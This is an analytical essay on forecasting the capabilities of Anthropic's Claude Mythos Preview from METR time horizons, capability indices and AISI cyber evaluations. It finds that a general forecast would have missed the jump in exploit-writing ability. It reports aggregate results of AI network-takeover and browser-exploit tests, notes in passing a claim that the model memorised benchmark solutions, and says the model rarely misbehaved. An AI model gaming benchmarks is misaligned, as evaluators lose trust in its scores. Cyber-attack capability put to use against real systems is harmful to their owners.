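Until 26 March, outsiders had only trends to go on. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) then reported that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released. The company had left descriptions of the model in a publicly searchable data store. According to Fortune's *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful secret Mythos AI model* (2026), a draft blog post named the model and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* reported that the drafts also called it very expensive to run.

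The leak proved that the model existed and gave a clue to its size, but it contained no figure that outsiders could use in an estimate. GPT-4.5 had also been expensive, but it wasn't much of an advance in coding, and companies routinely praise their next product. The warning about hacking was more informative because it was specific, though such warnings can also serve as advertising.

### The time-horizon estimate

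If the longest tasks that models can handle double in length every *d* days, a time horizon of $h_0$ grows after *t* days to

$$h = h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, which had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months (122 days), the forecast for Mythos Preview is 12 × 2^0.5, or about 17 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

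This match depends partly on hindsight. The four-month doubling time comes from later publications, such as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which in May calculated 4.2 months from METR's 80% time horizons. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had given doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023.

The starting value changed as well. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14 hours, close to the figure METR first published. METR then fixed a modelling mistake. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the fix lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. An outsider who made the estimate in early March would have used the higher, uncorrected value.

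| When the outsider makes the estimate | Opus 4.6's time horizon | Doubling time | Forecast for 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 14 hours | 89 days | 23 hours |
| Early March | 14 hours | 131 days | 19 hours |
| Late March | 12 hours | 89 days | 19 hours |
| Late March | 12 hours | 131 days | 17 hours |
| With hindsight | 12 hours | 122 days | 17 hours |

Even the late-March rows mix old and new data. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons more than those of earlier models, which made the trend less steep, so the doubling times from January were probably a little too short.

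All five forecasts are inside METR's interval, but almost any reasonable forecast would have been. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which turns the 17-hour forecast into a range of about 8 to 93 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so METR could set a rough minimum for Mythos Preview but couldn't say how far above it the model was. Todd had inferred a time horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's own index, and METR's result doesn't rule that out. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's main authors, had warned in January that people overstate the precision of these measurements.

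The 80% time horizon is a better test because it was still within the range of METR's tasks. Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes, so a four-month doubling time gives 99 minutes for Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News, 2026) gives the actual result as 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam's version of METR's chart shows nearer four hours. On the lower figure, Mythos Preview's horizon was almost twice as long as forecast. It had already matched the median end-of-year forecast from experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute.

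But Opus 4.6 was weaker at 80% than its 50% time horizon would suggest. GPT-5.2 had already reached 66 minutes at 80% in December. An outsider who started from GPT-5.2 and applied METR's 89-day doubling time would have forecast 2 hours 44 minutes, close to the actual result. Todd had called the 80% horizon the figure to watch for signs of an acceleration, and had expected about six hours, well above the actual result.

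*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) came closer than any of these simple extrapolations. From the relation between benchmark scores and time horizons in 14 earlier models, Donahue predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%. The prediction is dated 7 April, a month before METR published its result. The prediction is good evidence that benchmark scores predict time horizons, although other curves fitted to a larger set of models gave anything from 8 to 27 hours. However, Donahue used scores that Anthropic published with the announcement, so no outsider could have made the same prediction while the model was secret.

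Expert judgement had been less accurate than mechanical extrapolation even before Mythos Preview. In January, a METR researcher forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, the researcher considered this far too low and said so in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November and assumed a doubling time of about six months, roughly twice the doubling time METR published two weeks later.

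### The capability index and Anthropic's version of it

The same exercise works for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at the end of 2025, with a score of 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At 15 points a year, about the pace at the time, the best score should have reached 159.7 by 7 April. Starting instead from Opus 4.6's score of 155.2 gives 157.7. Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year would lower these forecasts by only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

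Epoch AI had published no official score for Mythos Preview when Todd looked for one, so outsiders estimated it. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* applied Epoch AI's method to the results in Anthropic's system card and got 160.4. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark and adding several others raised the score to 161.5. The first score put the model one month ahead of the industry's trend (range −1 to 3.7 months), and the second put it two months ahead (range 0.3 to 4.5 months). The forecasts of 158 to 160 were therefore less than four points too low, a small error for an index that gave GPT-5.5 a 90% interval ten points wide.

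The model looked much more exceptional on Anthropic's AECI, where it scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that gain would have taken seven months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that the two scales are not directly comparable, but Point Estimate converted the AECI result to the public scale and got 161, so the two results can be roughly reconciled.

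| Part of the 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 | Approximate points |
|---|---|
| Two months of ordinary progress | 2.5 |
| Making up for Opus 4.6 being below the industry's trend | 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview being above the industry's trend | 2.0 |
| Differences between the two indices | 2.2 |

This division assumes that a point is the same size on both scales, which is only approximately true, but it shows why the two indices gave such different impressions. The trend in Anthropic's chart includes only Anthropic's models, so catching up with competitors looks like an acceleration. The public trend includes every company's models, and Mythos Preview was only about two points above it.

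The 2.2 points in the last row come mostly from Opus 4.6, which scores about 2.7 points lower on AECI than on the public index. Anthropic calculates AECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Todd's best guess is that these include more coding and long agent tasks than the public index, where progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores. If so, a model that improved most on agent tasks would gain more on AECI than on the public index.

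Neither index measures this model precisely. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for it, so its AECI score has large error bars. The public-scale estimates are not fully independent of AECI, because the conversion to 161 reuses Anthropic's data. Some of the published scores may be too high. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, but OpenAI had found that at least 16% of the problems have flaws that cause many correct solutions to be rejected. Point Estimate suggests that the model memorised solutions, but Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for the improvement.

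The choice of date could also affect whether Mythos Preview appears ahead of the trend. Point Estimate dated the other models by their general release, but used the announcement date for Mythos Preview because it hadn't been generally released. Anthropic could have released the same model months after announcing it, and by then it might no longer have been ahead of the trend.

### What the general estimates missed about hacking

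Some public evidence had already suggested that AI was becoming more useful to hackers. In December 2025, AISI reported that models were improving at cyber tasks of every difficulty. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Bloomberg reported in February that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon announced the same month that Russian hackers had used AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls. In March, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini told a security conference that language models were probably the biggest change in the field since the internet.

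These signs showed the direction of change but not its speed. In November, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be 19% longer after two months. AISI shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February but didn't publish the change until May. The shorter doubling time implies a 34% increase over two months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so its cyber time horizon was too long for AISI to measure well.

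A more realistic test used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker who already has access must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

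Three completions in ten attempts is a small sample. Even if both models had the same chance of finishing, Mythos Preview would have made all three completions about one time in ten. The higher average number of steps makes luck a less likely explanation, as does AISI's later test of a newer version of the model. That version finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, that no model had finished before.

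Opus 4.6's performance on the network was the public proxy that came closest to predicting this. Its best attempt completed 28 of the 32 steps, according to Point Estimate, so forecasters could expect a somewhat better model to finish before long. Looking only at completed attacks would have given them no such warning, since every earlier model had scored zero. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon indicated that the network attack would be the next task AI completed.

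Even the partial scores did not indicate how much better the model would be at exploiting browser bugs. In Anthropic's test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit less than 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72% of the time. Most of the successes relied on two bugs that Mozilla has since fixed, and the test left out Firefox's other defences. Without those two bugs, Mythos Preview generally made only partial progress. The jump in success rate therefore exaggerates the change in danger to Firefox users, but no public trend pointed to a jump of anything like that size.

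So a reasonable forecast of general capability would have missed much of the change in cyber risk. The forecast would have been off by a month or two on the ECI, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that the model was seven months ahead of the cyber trend. If Opus 4.6 was on that trend, hacking ability advanced by about nine months' worth of ordinary progress in two months. An outsider who inferred cyber risk from the general score would have allowed for only two months' worth. The leaked draft included a warning about hacking, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic claimed a step change in cybersecurity when it confirmed the model. But an outsider couldn't have used either claim to estimate how many months of progress the model represented.

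It is harder to determine whether the forecast of harm would have been wrong. AISI's network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anthropic also limited access to about 50 organisations for defensive work, largely because of the model's hacking ability. The low number of attacks with it is therefore weak evidence of what a public release would have caused.

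An outsider who had correctly forecast Mythos Preview's capability would still have had no way of knowing that its behaviour had improved, which would have left another gap in the estimate. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially every available measure, yet judged the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models, though still very low. The model rarely misbehaved, but its greater ability made the consequences potentially worse when it did.

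### A threshold on a smooth trend, or a real break

Point Estimate's explanation is that the model's hacking ability was roughly what the trend predicted. Pooling several cyber tests, it estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, and only 2.6 months ahead at the 90th percentile. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out within a month of the announcement and cost a fraction as much per token, did about as well. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can make programs crash, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend.

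A smooth improvement in reliability can still abruptly raise a model's chance of completing a whole attack. Suppose every step of the network attack is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first failure. A model that averages 16 steps then has a 95.3% chance of completing each step, and one that averages 22 has a 97.6% chance. That gain of about two percentage points raises the chance of completing all 32 steps from 22% to 46%. Both models finished less often than this, probably because some steps are harder than others.

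Epoch AI's analysis supports a real break from the trend, at least in writing exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months ahead. Most of Point Estimate's range falls outside that interval. The two analyses differ partly because they used different evidence. Several early comparisons, including AISI's first test, used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received in April. Some also relied on tests such as CyberGym that the best models had nearly saturated, which made the gap to GPT-5.5 look small. By June, Epoch AI could include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder tests on which the April version was far ahead.

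Epoch AI's case is stronger because Epoch had better tests and the right version of the model, but its case applies to only part of hacking. The evidence of a jump in the ability to find bugs is weaker. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false ones.

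The two readings are compatible. Mythos Preview seems to have been a large advance in writing exploits but only slightly above the general trend. Its greater reliability on long tasks let it complete attacks that earlier models had left unfinished.

Nobody could tell at the time whether the faster pace would last. Todd thought it most likely that Anthropic had caught up with its competitors, or had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. The model cost customers about five times as much, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, but acknowledged that it couldn't support this publicly because the details were sensitive. AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. In autumn, METR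 found that AECI was still growing rapidly, which makes a one-time jump at Anthropic less likely but doesn't establish whether the faster pace continued for hacking.

The successful general forecast is also only one data point. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that extrapolation is equally likely to be a good method, which produces an acceptable forecast 90% of the time, or a poor one, which does so 60% of the time. One success raises the probability that the method is good from 50% to only 60%. The missed jump in hacking is also weak evidence of how often such misses happen, because people study Mythos Preview for its unusual hacking ability. It does show that a general forecast can be nearly right while a specific danger grows much faster. To estimate how often that happens, an analyst would have to repeat the exercise on a series of models chosen before anyone knew their results.
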